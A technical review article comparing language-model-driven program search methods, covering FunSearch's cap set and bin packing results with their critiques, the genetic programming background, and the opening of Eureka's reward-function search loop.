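# Language models as algorithm designers in evolutionary and search loops: FunSearch, Eureka and Evolution of Heuristics compared

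## How a language model can serve inside a program search

Program search with a language model is a way of designing algorithms automatically. A large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code to continue a given text, writes a program. Ordinary software runs and grades the program, and the better programs go back into the model's prompt for it to improve on. Since 2022, researchers have used such loops to find mathematical constructions, packing and routing rules, and training signals for simulated robots. The idea of evolving programs by trial and selection is decades older, and much of the vocabulary comes from that earlier work.

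### The search problem and the loop

Write P for the set of programs that a problem's formulation allows, the *search space*, and F for the *scoring function*, the automatic procedure that runs a program and returns its grade. The task is to find a program p in P for which F(p) is as high as possible. Usually F runs p on several inputs x₁, …, xₘ and averages the results:

F(p) = (1/m) · [f(p, x₁) + … + f(p, xₘ)]

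Computing a program's score F(p) is routine, but finding a program that achieves a desired score is hard. Programs are discrete text, and changing one character can make the best program crash, so the search has no gradient to follow. There are also far too many programs to try them all. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes its target problems as "easy to evaluate" but "hard to solve". Its standard example is the class of NP-complete optimisation problems, where a computer can quickly measure the quality of an answer, but most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists for finding the best one.

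Exact methods guarantee the best answer, but they often require too much computation as the problem grows (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization*). The usual alternative is a *heuristic*, a practical rule for making decisions that is fast but carries no such guarantee. Good heuristics take expertise to design, and program search tries to automate that work. Searching for a rule has an advantage over searching for a single answer, because a rule for packing parcels can be used again tomorrow, when the parcels are different.

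Stripped of detail, the loop looks like this:

```
population = [starting program, with its score]
repeat until the sample budget runs out:
    parents   = select(population)            # high scores are more likely
    prompt    = task description + code of the parents
    candidate = language_model(prompt)
    outcome   = run(candidate, test inputs)   # under a time limit
    if outcome is valid:
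        population.add(candidate, score(outcome))
return the highest-scoring program in the population
```

A *candidate* is one program that the model proposes for scoring. The *population* is the store of candidates from which the loop draws parents for new prompts, and *selection* is the rule that picks them by score. The *sample budget* is the number of candidates that a run may generate and score. Each candidate has a time limit because some never finish. In *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) set the limit at 20 or 50 seconds, depending on the problem. They also built a version of the loop that is close to the smallest possible, with a population of one program. The prompt shows the best program so far, the model writes another, and the new program replaces the old one only if it scores better. In the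 basic loop, the model's weights stay fixed and only the prompt changes, so any progress a run makes is stored in the population.

### A worked example: online bin packing

Bin packing is the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few equal bins as possible. In the online version, the items arrive one at a time, and each must be placed permanently before the next one is known. Cutting pipes from stock lengths and placing jobs on a computing cluster are problems of this type. Two simple heuristics dominate in practice. *First fit* puts the item into the first open bin with enough room. *Best fit* puts it into the fullest open bin that can still hold it. Both open a new bin only when the item fits in none of the open ones.

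For example, items of size 6, 5, 3, 4 and 2 arrive in that order and go into bins of capacity 10. Their sizes add up to 20, so the best possible packing uses two bins. The table compares best fit with a rule that uses the tightest bin only if the item fills it exactly, and otherwise uses the roomiest open bin that has space. It shows the free space in each open bin after every step.

| Item | Best fit | Exact fit, otherwise roomiest |
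|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
| 3 | 1, 5 | 4, 2 |
| 4 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 8 | 0, 0 |

Best fit goes wrong when it puts the third item, the 3, into the first bin, which leaves a one-unit gap that nothing can fill. It ends up with two such gaps and needs a third bin. The other rule leaves gaps of four and two units, which the last two items happen to fill. Romera-Paredes and colleagues saw the same general strategy, placing an item only where it fits tightly or leaves plenty of room, in several of the rules that their system FunSearch discovered. The discovered rules beat first fit and best fit on every dataset the researchers tried.

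As code, the new rule is three lines:

```python
def score(item, bins):      # bins: free space in each open bin with room
    left = bins - item      # free space after placing the item
    return np.where(left == 0, 1000, left)
```

The last line gives a bin 1,000 points if the item fills it exactly, and otherwise one point per unit left over. Best fit differs only in that line, which would read `return -left`. The rest of the program, called the *skeleton*, is fixed, and a person writes it once. It takes the items in order, lists the open bins with room, calls `score`, puts the item into the bin with the most points, opens a new bin when the list is empty and counts the bins at the end. The prompt for a new rule can show a language model the best-fit version of the function, followed by the first line of a second function with the body missing. The model completes the second function,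 the skeleton runs it, and the bin count determines its grade. *Evolution of Heuristics* (2024), for example, divides a lower bound on the number of bins by the number that the rule used. On the five items above, that gives best fit 2/3 and the new rule 2/2.

A five-item test is weak evidence, though. Sending every item to the emptiest bin is an old heuristic called *worst fit*, one of the hand-made rules described in *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a benchmark of packing rules written by language models. Worst fit also needs only two bins on this list. The exact-fit clause helps on a list such as 6, 5, 4, 5, where worst fit needs three bins and the new rule needs two. But on 6, 5, 3, 5 the new rule puts the 3 in the five-unit gap and needs three bins, while best fit needs two. Over the three lists together, best fit and the new rule tie at seven bins each. The choice of test lists therefore decides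 which rule looks better, so a serious scoring function averages over much more data. *Evolution of Heuristics* uses five lists of 5,000 items. Researchers then test the winning rule on *held-out instances*, which played no part in the search, to see whether it generalises.

### Genetic programming and its hand-made parts

People were evolving packing rules long before language models could write them. *Genetic programming*, which John Koza's work popularized in 1992, keeps a population of small programs as trees. The leaves of a tree are inputs or constants, and the inner nodes are operations on them. *A Genetic Programming Hyper-Heuristic Approach to Automated Packing* (Hyde, 2010) gives the simple example of a tree for C − (S + F), which computes the space that would remain in a bin after adding a new item. Here C is the bin's capacity, S is the size of the new item, and F is the total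 size of the items already in the bin.

A run begins with random trees. The system scores them all, picks parents with a preference for good scores, and builds the next generation with a few fixed operators. Crossover swaps random branches between two parents. Mutation replaces a random branch of one parent with a new random branch. Reproduction copies a parent unchanged. Anything that turns existing candidates into new ones is called a *variation operator*. A method that searches a space of heuristics, rather than the solutions of one problem, is called a *hyper-heuristic*. *Evolving bin packing heuristics with genetic programming* (Burke, Hyde and Kendall, 2006) used this approach to evolve packing rules that matched first fit, and a follow-up a year later matched best fit.

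Hyde's thesis shows how much of such an experiment a person has to set up. For the first round, he supplied six operations and the three inputs C, F and S, and ran 1,000 trees for 50 generations. The skeleton tried the bins in turn and put the item into the first one for which the tree returned a positive number. One of the evolved trees was S ≤ C − F, which is equivalent to first fit. Twenty rules, each evolved on the same 20 lists of 120 items, needed 1,043.7 bins on average to pack all the lists, against 1,044 for first fit and 1,038 for best fit. Hyde blamed the disappointing result on the skeleton. He rewrote it so that the tree scored every bin and the item went into the one with the highest score, and he dropped the absolute-value operation because it might do harm. Rules from later rounds beat best fit.

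The improved skeleton still differed from the one in the worked example because it always included an empty bin among the choices. With that skeleton, a tree that favours roomy bins, such as (C − F) × (2C − S − F), puts every item into a new bin. The "roomiest bin" rule works in the worked example only because the skeleton there restricts the choice to bins already in use.

This dependence on manual choices was the main limit on the search, because a person must list the permitted operations before the run starts and the search can use no others. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call the design of such a list non-trivial and specific to each problem, and count hand-defined components among the fundamental limitations of hyper-heuristics. The search operators also change code without regard to its meaning. For example, mutation might turn C − F into C + C in the rule S ≤ C − F. The condition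 would then always hold, and every item would go into the first bin whether or not there was room. Hyde's system could identify such trees as useless only by running them.

### The language model as variation operator

A model trained on human code can use anything in the programming language, so it doesn't need a list of permitted parts. It reads the parent program and the task description before it proposes a change. Lehman and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, were the first to use such a model as the mutation operator. They argued that because the training data of code models include sequences of edits, a model can approximate the changes a human programmer would be likely to make. In their main experiment, the loop produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs, each of which built a walking robot in a two-dimensional simulation.

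Meyerson and colleagues soon added crossover in *Language Model Crossover* (2023). They listed several parents in one prompt and used the model's continuation as offspring. *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly, 2024) presents a complete evolutionary algorithm whose operators work by prompting a model. These systems need less human input, but a person still writes the scoring function and, in most cases, a starting program and a skeleton.

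The resulting rules can look very different from anything in Hyde's trees. The best packing rule in *HiFo-Prompt* (2025), a later system of the same family, starts from 1/(1 + r³), where r is the space left after placing the item, and multiplies it by random noise. It then compares r with 40 per cent of the average free space and gives a bell-shaped bonus to bins close to that threshold. Neither the 40 per cent nor the cube comes from packing theory. The loop kept this program because it scored well as a whole, which does not show that each part helps.

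Replacing blind edits with informed ones can also reduce the variety of programs a search explores. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection and had a language model change a small program 300 times in a row, accepting every valid result. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that the chain had already visited, and most of the variation was in details such as "left" for "right". Random branch replacement showed no comparable narrowing. The programs came from a toy language of 17 primitives for steering an agent around a grid, so the percentages may not carry over to Python. But the narrowing persisted across different prompts and models, and it is plausible for any model that has learned what typical code looks like. A loop that relies on a language model for variation probably needs to protect diversity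 through how it stores candidates and picks parents. Lehman and colleagues did this in 2022 with an archive that keeps good programs of many different kinds.

### From packing rules to reward functions

A packing rule is easy to score because it only has to be run once over some lists of items. A *reward function*, the code that tells a reinforcement learning agent at each step how well it is doing, is harder to score. For each one, the scoring function must first train an agent on it by trial and error and then measure how well that agent performs the actual task. The score therefore also depends on the learning algorithm and its settings, as Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) point out in *EUREKA*.

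Eureka, which searches for reward functions, dates from October 2023. FunSearch, which evolves one function inside a fixed skeleton, appeared in *Nature* on 14 December 2023. Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), which evolves a description of each idea in words along with its code, followed in January 2024.

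## FunSearch: evolving one function inside a fixed program

FunSearch, short for "searching in the function space", is a Google DeepMind system. Its best-known results concern the cap set problem in pure mathematics, which is also a convenient running example because small cases can be worked out on paper.

The cap set problem concerns lists of n digits, or vectors, in which every digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different vectors form a line if their digits in each position are either all the same or all different. Equivalently, the three vectors add up to all zeros when each position is summed modulo 3, where 1 + 2 = 0. A *cap set* is a collection of vectors that contains no line, and the problem is to find how large a cap set can be in n dimensions. For n = 2 the answer is four, and 00, 01, 10 and 11 form one such set. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to n = 6.

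### The skeleton and the part that changes

A FunSearch user supplies a skeleton, a scoring function called `evaluate`, and a first version of the function that the search will change. For cap sets, the program in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* looks roughly like this:

```python
def evaluate(n):                 # fixed: the score is the size of the set
    return len(solve(n))

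def solve(n):                    # fixed: the skeleton
    order = sorted(all_vectors(n), key=lambda v: priority(v, n), reverse=True)
    capset = []
    for v in order:
        if not completes_a_line(v, capset):
            capset.append(v)
    return capset

def priority(v, n):              # the only part that evolves
    return 0.0
```

The skeleton is a greedy procedure that assigns each vector a priority, goes through them from highest to lowest, and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The starting function gives every vector the same priority, so the procedure takes them in dictionary order. It then accepts exactly the vectors that contain no 2, which gives a set of 2ⁿ vectors, or 256 in eight dimensions, and only a better order can produce a larger set.

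With this division of labour, a candidate that runs can't produce an invalid cap set. A poor priority function gives a small set, but that set can still be scored, so the search has something to build on. The division also narrows the search space. For instance, a vector's priority can't depend on which vectors are already in the set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues were surprised that such simple functions did so well, and they got no better results when they let the function take the current set into account.

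### What the model sees

Each prompt contains two earlier versions of the function (k = 2), sorted by score, and the first line of a third:

```python
def priority_v0(v, n): ...       # the lower-scoring parent
def priority_v1(v, n): ...       # the higher-scoring parent
def priority_v2(v, n):           # the model writes this body
```

The numbering makes the parents look like a series of improvements, which a model trained on code will presumably try to continue. The prompt does not include the skeleton. In the researchers' tests, two parents worked better than one, and adding more brought diminishing returns.

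For the published results, the researchers used Codey, a code model based on Google's PaLM 2, without training it further. They chose a fast model over a better but slower one because their results took on the order of a million samples. The model generates four candidates from each prompt. An evaluator runs each candidate and discards those that crash, exceed the time or memory limit (30 seconds and 2 GB for cap sets), or return invalid output.

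### Islands, clusters and a falling temperature

FunSearch keeps ten separate populations, called islands, and each starts from the user's program. To build a prompt, the system picks an island at random, takes both parent programs from it, and later stores any valid offspring there. Every four hours it ranks the islands by their best program and wipes the five worst. Each wiped island restarts from the best program on a randomly chosen surviving island. This ends stuck searches and gives promising ones more time.

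Within an island, programs that get identical scores on every test input form a cluster, however different their code. The system first picks a cluster and then a program inside it. If sᵢ is the score of cluster i, the probability of picking that cluster is

Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T), with T = T₀ · (1 − (c mod N) / N)

Here c is the number of programs on the island, T₀ is 0.1 and N is 30,000. The temperature T controls how strongly the rule favours high scores. It falls steadily from 0.1 towards zero as programs are added to the island, and returns to 0.1 after every 30,000 programs.

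Even at the highest temperature in this cycle, T = 0.1, sampling strongly favors the clusters with the best scores. The published pseudocode does not rescale the scores, and the score for a cap set is its size, so a cluster whose cap set is larger by one vector is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to be picked. For problems scored in whole numbers, the rule almost always chooses the best cluster, and most of the variety has to come from the islands and the randomness of the model.

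The second choice, within the cluster, is meant to favour shorter programs. The Methods section defines ℓᵢ as the negative length of program i in characters and gives

ℓ̃ᵢ = (ℓᵢ − min ℓ) / (max ℓ + 10⁻⁶), with probability proportional to exp(ℓ̃ᵢ / T_program)

where T_program is 1. Taken literally, this formula does the opposite of its stated purpose. Every ℓ is negative, so the denominator is negative as well, and the shortest program ends up with the lowest value. Two programs of 200 and 400 characters get −1 and 0, which makes the longer one 2.7 times as likely. With ordinary lengths and a minus sign in the exponent, the shorter program would be 1.6 times as likely, and this is presumably what the researchers meant.

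FunSearch typically uses 15 samplers, which query the model, and 150 evaluators, which score candidate programs on ordinary processors. They all run asynchronously, so a program that takes minutes to score doesn't delay the others.

### A record in eight dimensions

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) gives the previous record as 496. Earlier constructions combined smaller cap sets in complicated ways, whereas FunSearch started from the constant function above.

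The researchers could also work out the structure of the new set because they had the program that generated it. The program produced the vectors in order of priority. The first 128 contained no 0, the next 256 had exactly four nonzero digits, and the last 128 had five. The evolved function checked whether the second digit matched the last, the third matched the second-last, and the fourth matched the third-last, which gave the researchers the idea of counting matches. The first 128 are exactly the zero-free vectors in which at least two of these three pairs match, and longer conditions of the same type describe the rest. The result resembles the Hill cap, a set of 112 vectors from 1973 that is the largest possible in six dimensions.

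Mathematicians care less about the size of cap sets in one particular dimension than about how fast that size grows with dimension. If A is a cap set, then joining any two of its vectors end to end gives a cap set in twice as many dimensions, with |A|² members. A cap set of size cⁿ in n dimensions therefore guarantees that cap sets can keep growing by a factor of c per dimension. The *capacity* C is the best such rate, the supremum of |A|^(1/n) over all cap sets. The new record gives a rate of 512^(1/8) ≈ 2.181, which is lower than the 112^(1/6) ≈ 2.196 already given by the Hill cap.

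In 2004, Yves Edel described a cleverer way of combining small cap sets that gives better lower bounds. It uses *admissible sets* to specify how to combine them. An admissible set is a collection of vectors with digits 0, 1 and 2. Every vector has the same number w of nonzero digits, and no two vectors have them in the same places. For any three vectors, there must also be a position where their digits are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2 in some order. The vectors 001, 010 and 100 are an example with n = 3 and w = 1. Since each choice of places can occur only once, the set has at most "n choose w" members. A set that reaches this limit is *full-size*, written I(n, w).

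Edel's bound was 2.2173. *New lower bounds for cap sets* (Tyrrell, 2022) raised it to 2.2180 using a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a list of logical constraints. FunSearch then found a full-size I(12, 7), with 792 vectors, which raised the bound to 2.2184.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also tried a modern solver on the same task, splitting each problem into 1,024 parts and running each part for at least 50 hours. On its own, the solver solved I(9, 5) but not I(10, 6). With hand-made constraints from Tyrrell's work, it reached I(11, 7). The solver has to set an enormous number of separate variables, while FunSearch only has to find a few lines of code that generate their values, which is an advantage only if the solution has a regular structure.

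### Reading a symmetry out of the code

The function for I(12, 7) loops over the 12 positions of a vector, with i running from 0 to 11. A typical line reads:

```python
if el[i] == 2 and el[i - 4] != 0:
    score -= 0.98 ** (30 - (i % 4))
```

The function compares each digit only with the one four places earlier, wrapping around from the start of the vector to the end. The 12 positions therefore split into four rings of three: {0, 4, 8}, {1, 5, 9}, {2, 6, 10} and {3, 7, 11}. Apart from looking up digits, the function uses the index i only through its remainder after division by 4, which is the same throughout a ring, so rotating the three digits of a ring leaves the priority unchanged.

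The first version of the function was hard to read, so the researchers ran FunSearch again with a different score. The new score was the size of the set minus a millionth of a point for each vector left out despite having a higher priority than some vector in the set. There are 531,441 vectors in 12 dimensions, so the total penalty was always less than the one point that each member added. The penalty pushed the search towards functions that describe the set directly instead of relying on the skeleton to filter out bad vectors. The new function was longer, but its pattern was easier to see. Davis (2024) reports in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* that Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team and an expert on cap sets, noticed the symmetry.

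A symmetric priority function does not guarantee a symmetric set, because the greedy procedure may still skip some of the rotated vectors. The researchers checked that this set was symmetric, then rewrote the skeleton so that it could build only symmetric sets. If rotations of a pattern are counted as the same, a ring of three digits can have only seven patterns in such a set, so each ring becomes a single symbol with seven possible values. In 24 dimensions, this reduces 3²⁴ (about 282 billion) vectors to 7⁸ (about 5.8 million) codes.

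FunSearch searched this smaller space and found a full-size I(15, 10), which gives a bound of 2.2195. An incomplete set in 21 dimensions gave 2.2200. The final bound of 2.2202 came from a set in 24 dimensions with 237,984 of the 346,104 possible vectors. Because these bounds are growth rates, the increase from 2.2180 to 2.2202 multiplies the guaranteed size in 1,000 dimensions by about 2.7.

Most of that gain came after people had read the code, but the search also favored sets with the symmetry. Fewer than 1% of full-size I(12, 7) sets have it, yet all three runs that found a full-size set found a symmetric one. Short programs tend to treat many positions alike, so a search over programs will probably find regular objects more often than random sampling would.

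### Where the bounds stand now

FunSearch's bound held until 2025, when X-evolve, another search that uses a language model, raised it to 2.2203. Hametner and Tyrrell (2026), in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, describe both systems as finding better admissible sets for Edel and Tyrrell's framework. They also prove that taking products of a single cap set never gives the best possible rate, so the rate from any finite record can be improved.

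The larger gains since then came from new constructions. Eric Naslund announced a bound of 2.22175, and in November 2026 Lu set the record by proving that C is greater than 2.2292 in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026). Lu's gain over FunSearch is about four times FunSearch's gain over Tyrrell. However, Lu's proof uses the 512-vector set, which gave a poor growth rate by itself. Lu deletes one coordinate, takes the 160 points that each come from two different vectors, and derives the proof's building blocks from them.

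These results are still far from the best upper bound, which *The cap set constant*, a web page that tracks the problem, lists as 2.756. *The Endless Exam* (2026) credits the best published sets in 10 and 11 dimensions, with 2,432 and 5,504 vectors, to constructions by Edel and by Karapetyan and Karapetyan, not to FunSearch.

### Success rates and cost

Success rates varied widely between problems. Only 4 of 140 runs found a cap set of size 512 in eight dimensions. Admissible sets were much easier. 3 of 5 runs found a full-size I(12, 7), 2 of 5 found a full-size symmetric I(15, 10), and all 15 runs on admissible sets beat Tyrrell's bound.

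FunSearch needed about two million programs to reach the I(15, 10) result. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that such an experiment with StarCoder, an open code model with 15 billion parameters, would take two days on 15 graphics processors and five ordinary servers. It would use 250 to 500 kWh of electricity and cost $800 to $1,400, which is less than a tenth of a cent per program.

However, only 2 in 5 runs found a full-size I(15, 10), so each success takes two and a half runs on average and costs $2,000 to $3,500. Even this estimate may be too low for StarCoder, which never found the full set in five attempts; both successes came from Codey. The researchers give no price for the runs in eight dimensions. If each cost the same, finding a set of 512 would have cost between $28,000 and $49,000, at 35 runs per success.

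### Which parts matter

The researchers used I(15, 10), which has 3,003 vectors, to test the parts of the system one at a time. They ran each version five times.

| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Full system with Codey | 2 of 5 |
| One parent per prompt | 1 of 5 |
| One island | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton for the priority function | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
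| Random mutations instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to separate 2 successes from 1, so the average set sizes are more informative. By that measure, the skeleton and the evolution of prompts mattered most (a version with no evolution never found the full set either). The researchers removed the skeleton by asking for code that outputs the complete ordered list of vectors, which leaves far more room for error. The version with one island found large sets but never a full one. The best evidence for including a second parent comes from another problem, cap sets in eight dimensions, where prompts with a single parent also did worse.

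The random-mutation test checked whether the system needs a language model. The researchers wrote a mutation procedure in the style of classic genetic programming that inserted, deleted and changed operations from a fixed list, such as addition, remainders, sums and square roots. They adjusted it so that it could in principle reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, repeatedly having to add missing operations by hand. After more than 50 million programs, no run got closer than 240 vectors to the full set, and progress had stopped.

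The team gave Davis figures for the best run that used a language model. The run began 1,161 vectors short of the full set. It was 468 short after 840 calls to the model, 75 short after 88,548 calls, and complete after 1,732,100 calls. The first 840 calls closed 60% of the gap. The last 75 vectors took 95% of the calls, so someone who needed only a good answer could have stopped very early.

Still, the random mutations did better than the researchers had expected, which they attribute partly to the skeleton and the evolutionary procedure. The comparison also depends on how well they designed the mutations. Codey beat one carefully tuned set of random edits by a wide margin, but that doesn't rule out another set that could compete with it.

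### Davis's critique

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published his review in January 2024, a few weeks after the *Nature* paper. He found the results moderately interesting but thought the excitement about them was unwarranted. One of his examples of that excitement is the headline of *Nature*'s own news item, "DeepMind AI outdoes human mathematicians on unsolved problem".

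Davis's main argument is that the model is never given the problem it is helping to solve. Each prompt contains two functions, and the model generates a third. This happens millions of times, while the surrounding algorithm directs the entire search. Davis argues that even a machine with superhuman mathematical ability in the model's place would have no opportunity to use that ability, because the prompts don't mention cap sets or the greedy algorithm. He concludes that FunSearch's success is not evidence about whether language models understand mathematics.

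This slightly overstates the case, because the function in the published skeleton has a one-line description that mentions adding elements to "the cap set". But the prompt leaves out the code that defines the problem, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues largely agree with Davis here. They write that the model probably uses little context about the problem and should be seen as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs with occasional interesting ideas. The random-mutation test suggests that the model contributes knowledge of how people write code, which is useful but is not mathematical understanding.

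Davis found the exchange between Ellenberg and the program the most interesting part of the project, and gave Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit for it. That seems too high, because the search produced a rare symmetric set for Ellenberg to look at, although nothing in FunSearch recognised the symmetry or worked out how to use it.

Davis also rejected one of the researchers' explanations for their success. They suggest that FunSearch scales well because it looks for objects that a short program can generate, known as objects of low Kolmogorov complexity. Davis points out that a short program can find the largest cap set in any dimension by trying every possibility. It would take absurdly long to run, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. His objection is correct about the technical term, but it doesn't refute the practical idea, because FunSearch's time limit rules out the brute-force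 program. The search therefore favors programs that are both short and fast.

He also asked two questions about method. The first was whether a more sophisticated skeleton with a simpler priority function would do better. The researchers briefly tried state-dependent functions, which only partly answers this. The second was which other problems the team had tried without success. The paper reports two more successes, on the corners problem and on the Shannon capacity of cycle graphs, which concerns error-free communication over a noisy channel. It lists no failures, so a reader can't tell how often the method works on a new problem.

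Davis's forecast for FunSearch has held up less well than his analysis of it. He considered it one of the "most niche and least promising" ways of applying AI to mathematics, but Google DeepMind has since built a more general successor, AlphaEvolve, and many other groups have developed the same basic loop.

### The packing rules

On online bin packing, the task from the worked example, the researchers evolved one rule for items with sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100 and bins of capacity 150. They trained it on 20 lists of 120 items and chose the best version on 20 lists of 250. The test sets from a standard library, OR1 to OR4, contain lists of 120, 250, 500 and 1,000 items. They evolved a second rule for sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve similar to the distribution of sizes in many real scheduling problems. The table gives the percentage by which the number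 of bins used exceeds a lower bound on the number needed.

| Test lists | FunSearch | Best fit | First fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 5.30 | 5.81 | 6.42 |
| OR2 | 4.19 | 6.06 | 6.45 |
| OR3 | 3.11 | 5.37 | 5.74 |
| OR4 | 2.47 | 4.94 | 5.23 |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 0.68 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 0.32 | 3.90 | 4.20 |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 0.03 | 3.79 | 4.00 |

The advantage grew with the number of items, even though the rules were trained only on the shortest lists. In ten separate runs on the Weibull problem, every evolved rule beat both baselines, with an average excess of 0.44% on the lists of 10,000 items.

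The rule for the OR lists is a chain of 11 conditions on the gap that an item would leave in a bin. A gap of at most 2 scores 4 points, a gap of 3 scores 3, gaps of 4 or 5 score 2, and gaps of 6 or 7 score 1. Gaps from 8 to 21 score between 0.9 and 0.98, and anything larger scores 0.99. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) shows that most of the chain is dead code. FunSearch's skeleton always includes empty bins among the choices, so at least one bin scores 0.99 and the rule never leaves a gap between 8 and 21. The rule takes a tight fit, with a gap of at most 7, if there is one and otherwise uses the first bin that would keep more than 21 units free.

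Suppose an item of size 50 arrives, and two open bins have 62 and 80 units free. Best fit puts the item in the first bin and leaves 12 units, which no later item can use because the smallest has size 20. The evolved rule puts it in the second and leaves 30 units, enough for an item of size 20 to 30. This only helps if enough items follow. Herrmann and Pallez found that best fit does better on average for lists of fewer than 90 items.

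The Weibull rule is much harder to understand. It uses a formula to score each bin from the item size and the free space, and flips the sign of the score unless the item would fill the bin exactly. It then subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez could follow the code up to this last step, but needed several sets of experiments to find out how the whole rule behaves. They conclude that readable code can still be opaque, even to specialists. This counts against the paper's general claim that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable.

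### Do the rules generalise?

*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart) tested three FunSearch rules, two rules from Evolution of Heuristics and five hand-made rules on 6,064 lists from 12 datasets. Best fit came first overall. The FunSearch rule described above came second, without winning any dataset outright. A shorter FunSearch rule for the same type of items won one dataset but came eighth overall. The Weibull rule was the worst on every dataset, including one whose sizes followed a Weibull distribution with different parameters. Its overall score for excess bins was 113.21, against 5.85 for best fit.

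They also adjusted the numerical constants in the rules with a standard tuning tool, using five lists per rule. On OR4, this tuning raised the best FunSearch rule's excess bins from 2.47% to 5.16%, slightly worse than best fit. The rule's advantage evidently depends on the right thresholds, and a small training sample can easily give the wrong ones.

In partial defence of the rules, they do generalise to longer lists, as Romera-Paredes and colleagues claimed. They also still clearly beat best fit when Sim and colleagues reran them on the original kinds of data. A rule that exploits a minimum item size of 20 can't be expected to work on data with smaller items. A company with a steady stream of similar items might well prefer a specialist rule, and could run the search again if its items changed.

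But this reply also weakens the original comparison. Best fit uses no information about the distribution of sizes, while FunSearch trained its rules on that distribution. Herrmann and Pallez also found no earlier research on either distribution. FunSearch therefore beat general-purpose rules on problems that apparently no expert had tried to solve, which is less impressive than beating the best human effort.

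They then made that effort themselves. They first replaced the 11 conditions with two: best fit where the gap would be below 7, and otherwise first fit among bins that would keep more than 21 units free. This matched the evolved rule exactly on 68.8% of 1,000 test lists and differed by fewer than two bins on the rest. They then developed a version with two adjustable parameters, which they report is simpler and more efficient than FunSearch's rules and works on a much wider range of lists. They conclude that the problem was fairly easy and that there is too little evidence of a scientifically interesting idea. The result can also be read more favourably to FunSearch, since their rule is a cleaned-up version of the one the search had found. As with the cap sets, people generalised a working example that the program had produced.

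## Eureka: searching for reward functions by training simulated robots

FunSearch could run two million programs in one experiment because scoring each one took seconds or minutes. Eureka, developed by researchers at NVIDIA and three American universities, has to train a simulated robot for every candidate reward function, so it tries only 400 per task. It compensates by using a more capable language model, GPT-4, and by giving it feedback that contains much more than a score.

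### The reward design problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives reward, and adjusts its *policy*, the rule that picks its next action, to collect more reward. Rewarding exactly what one wants often fails. *Hyperagents* (2026), which uses robot rewards as one of its test domains, describes a four-legged robot that should raise its torso as high as possible. With torso height as the reward, the robot always learns to stand as tall as it can. Jumping would raise its torso higher, but the robot would have to crouch first, which lowers its reward.

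In other tasks the obvious reward gives almost no signal. One of Eureka's test tasks has two robot hands pour from a kettle into a bucket, and an attempt succeeds only when the spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket. Hands moving at random will hardly ever get that close, so the agent rarely receives a reward to learn from. Researchers therefore write *shaped* rewards, which also give credit for partial progress, such as moving the fingers to the handle. In a survey that Ma and colleagues cite, 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were suboptimal.

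The *reward design problem*, a definition from 2010 that Ma and colleagues adopt, separates what the agent learns from and what people want. It has four parts: a simulated world, a set of possible reward functions, a learning algorithm A that turns a reward function R into a trained policy A(R), and a task measure F that gives any finished policy a score. The goal is to

choose R so that F(A(R)) is as high as possible.

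In Eureka, the reward function R is a piece of Python code. The agent is trained on R alone, without access to the fitness function F. The search compares candidates by F, not by how much reward the agents collected, so a function that gives 1,000 points per step has no advantage over one that gives a single point.

This division lets F be crude. For a robot arm learning to open a cabinet, F only checks whether the door has moved past 0.39. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) objects that a person still has to supply this check. The check may also leave out things people care about, but a one-line test of success is much easier to write than a reward that teaches a robot to pass it.

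### Sixteen candidates at a time

Eureka's first prompt contains a one-sentence task description, such as making a humanoid run as fast as possible, and part of the simulator's source code. A script extracts the part that defines what the robot can observe and leaves out any existing reward. The remaining instructions are the same for every task. They ask for a function that returns the total reward and, separately, each component of it. The loop then runs as follows:

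```
prompt = task description + environment code
best   = nothing yet
repeat 5 times:
    rewards = 16 samples from GPT-4
    for each R in rewards that runs:
        policy = train(R)              # the agent sees only R
        score  = F(policy)             # the search sees only F
    winner = the highest-scoring R of this round
    best   = the better of best and winner
    prompt = task description + environment code
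             + winner + report on the winner's training
return best
```

Eureka runs the whole procedure five times from scratch, producing 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 reward functions per task. Each candidate gets one training run with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The simulator, Isaac Gym, runs on graphics processors and can make training up to 1,000 times faster. Even so, each of the five search runs took up to a day on a machine with eight A100 processors, so all five could take most of a week.

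Each round samples 16 reward functions, at least one of which must run. If each runs with probability p, independently of the others, all 16 fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁶. The chance that a search stalls in its first round is therefore about 0.3% if p = 0.3 and 19% if p = 0.1. It is about 1% or less if p is at least 0.25. Ma and colleagues found at least one working reward function in the first round in every environment they tried.

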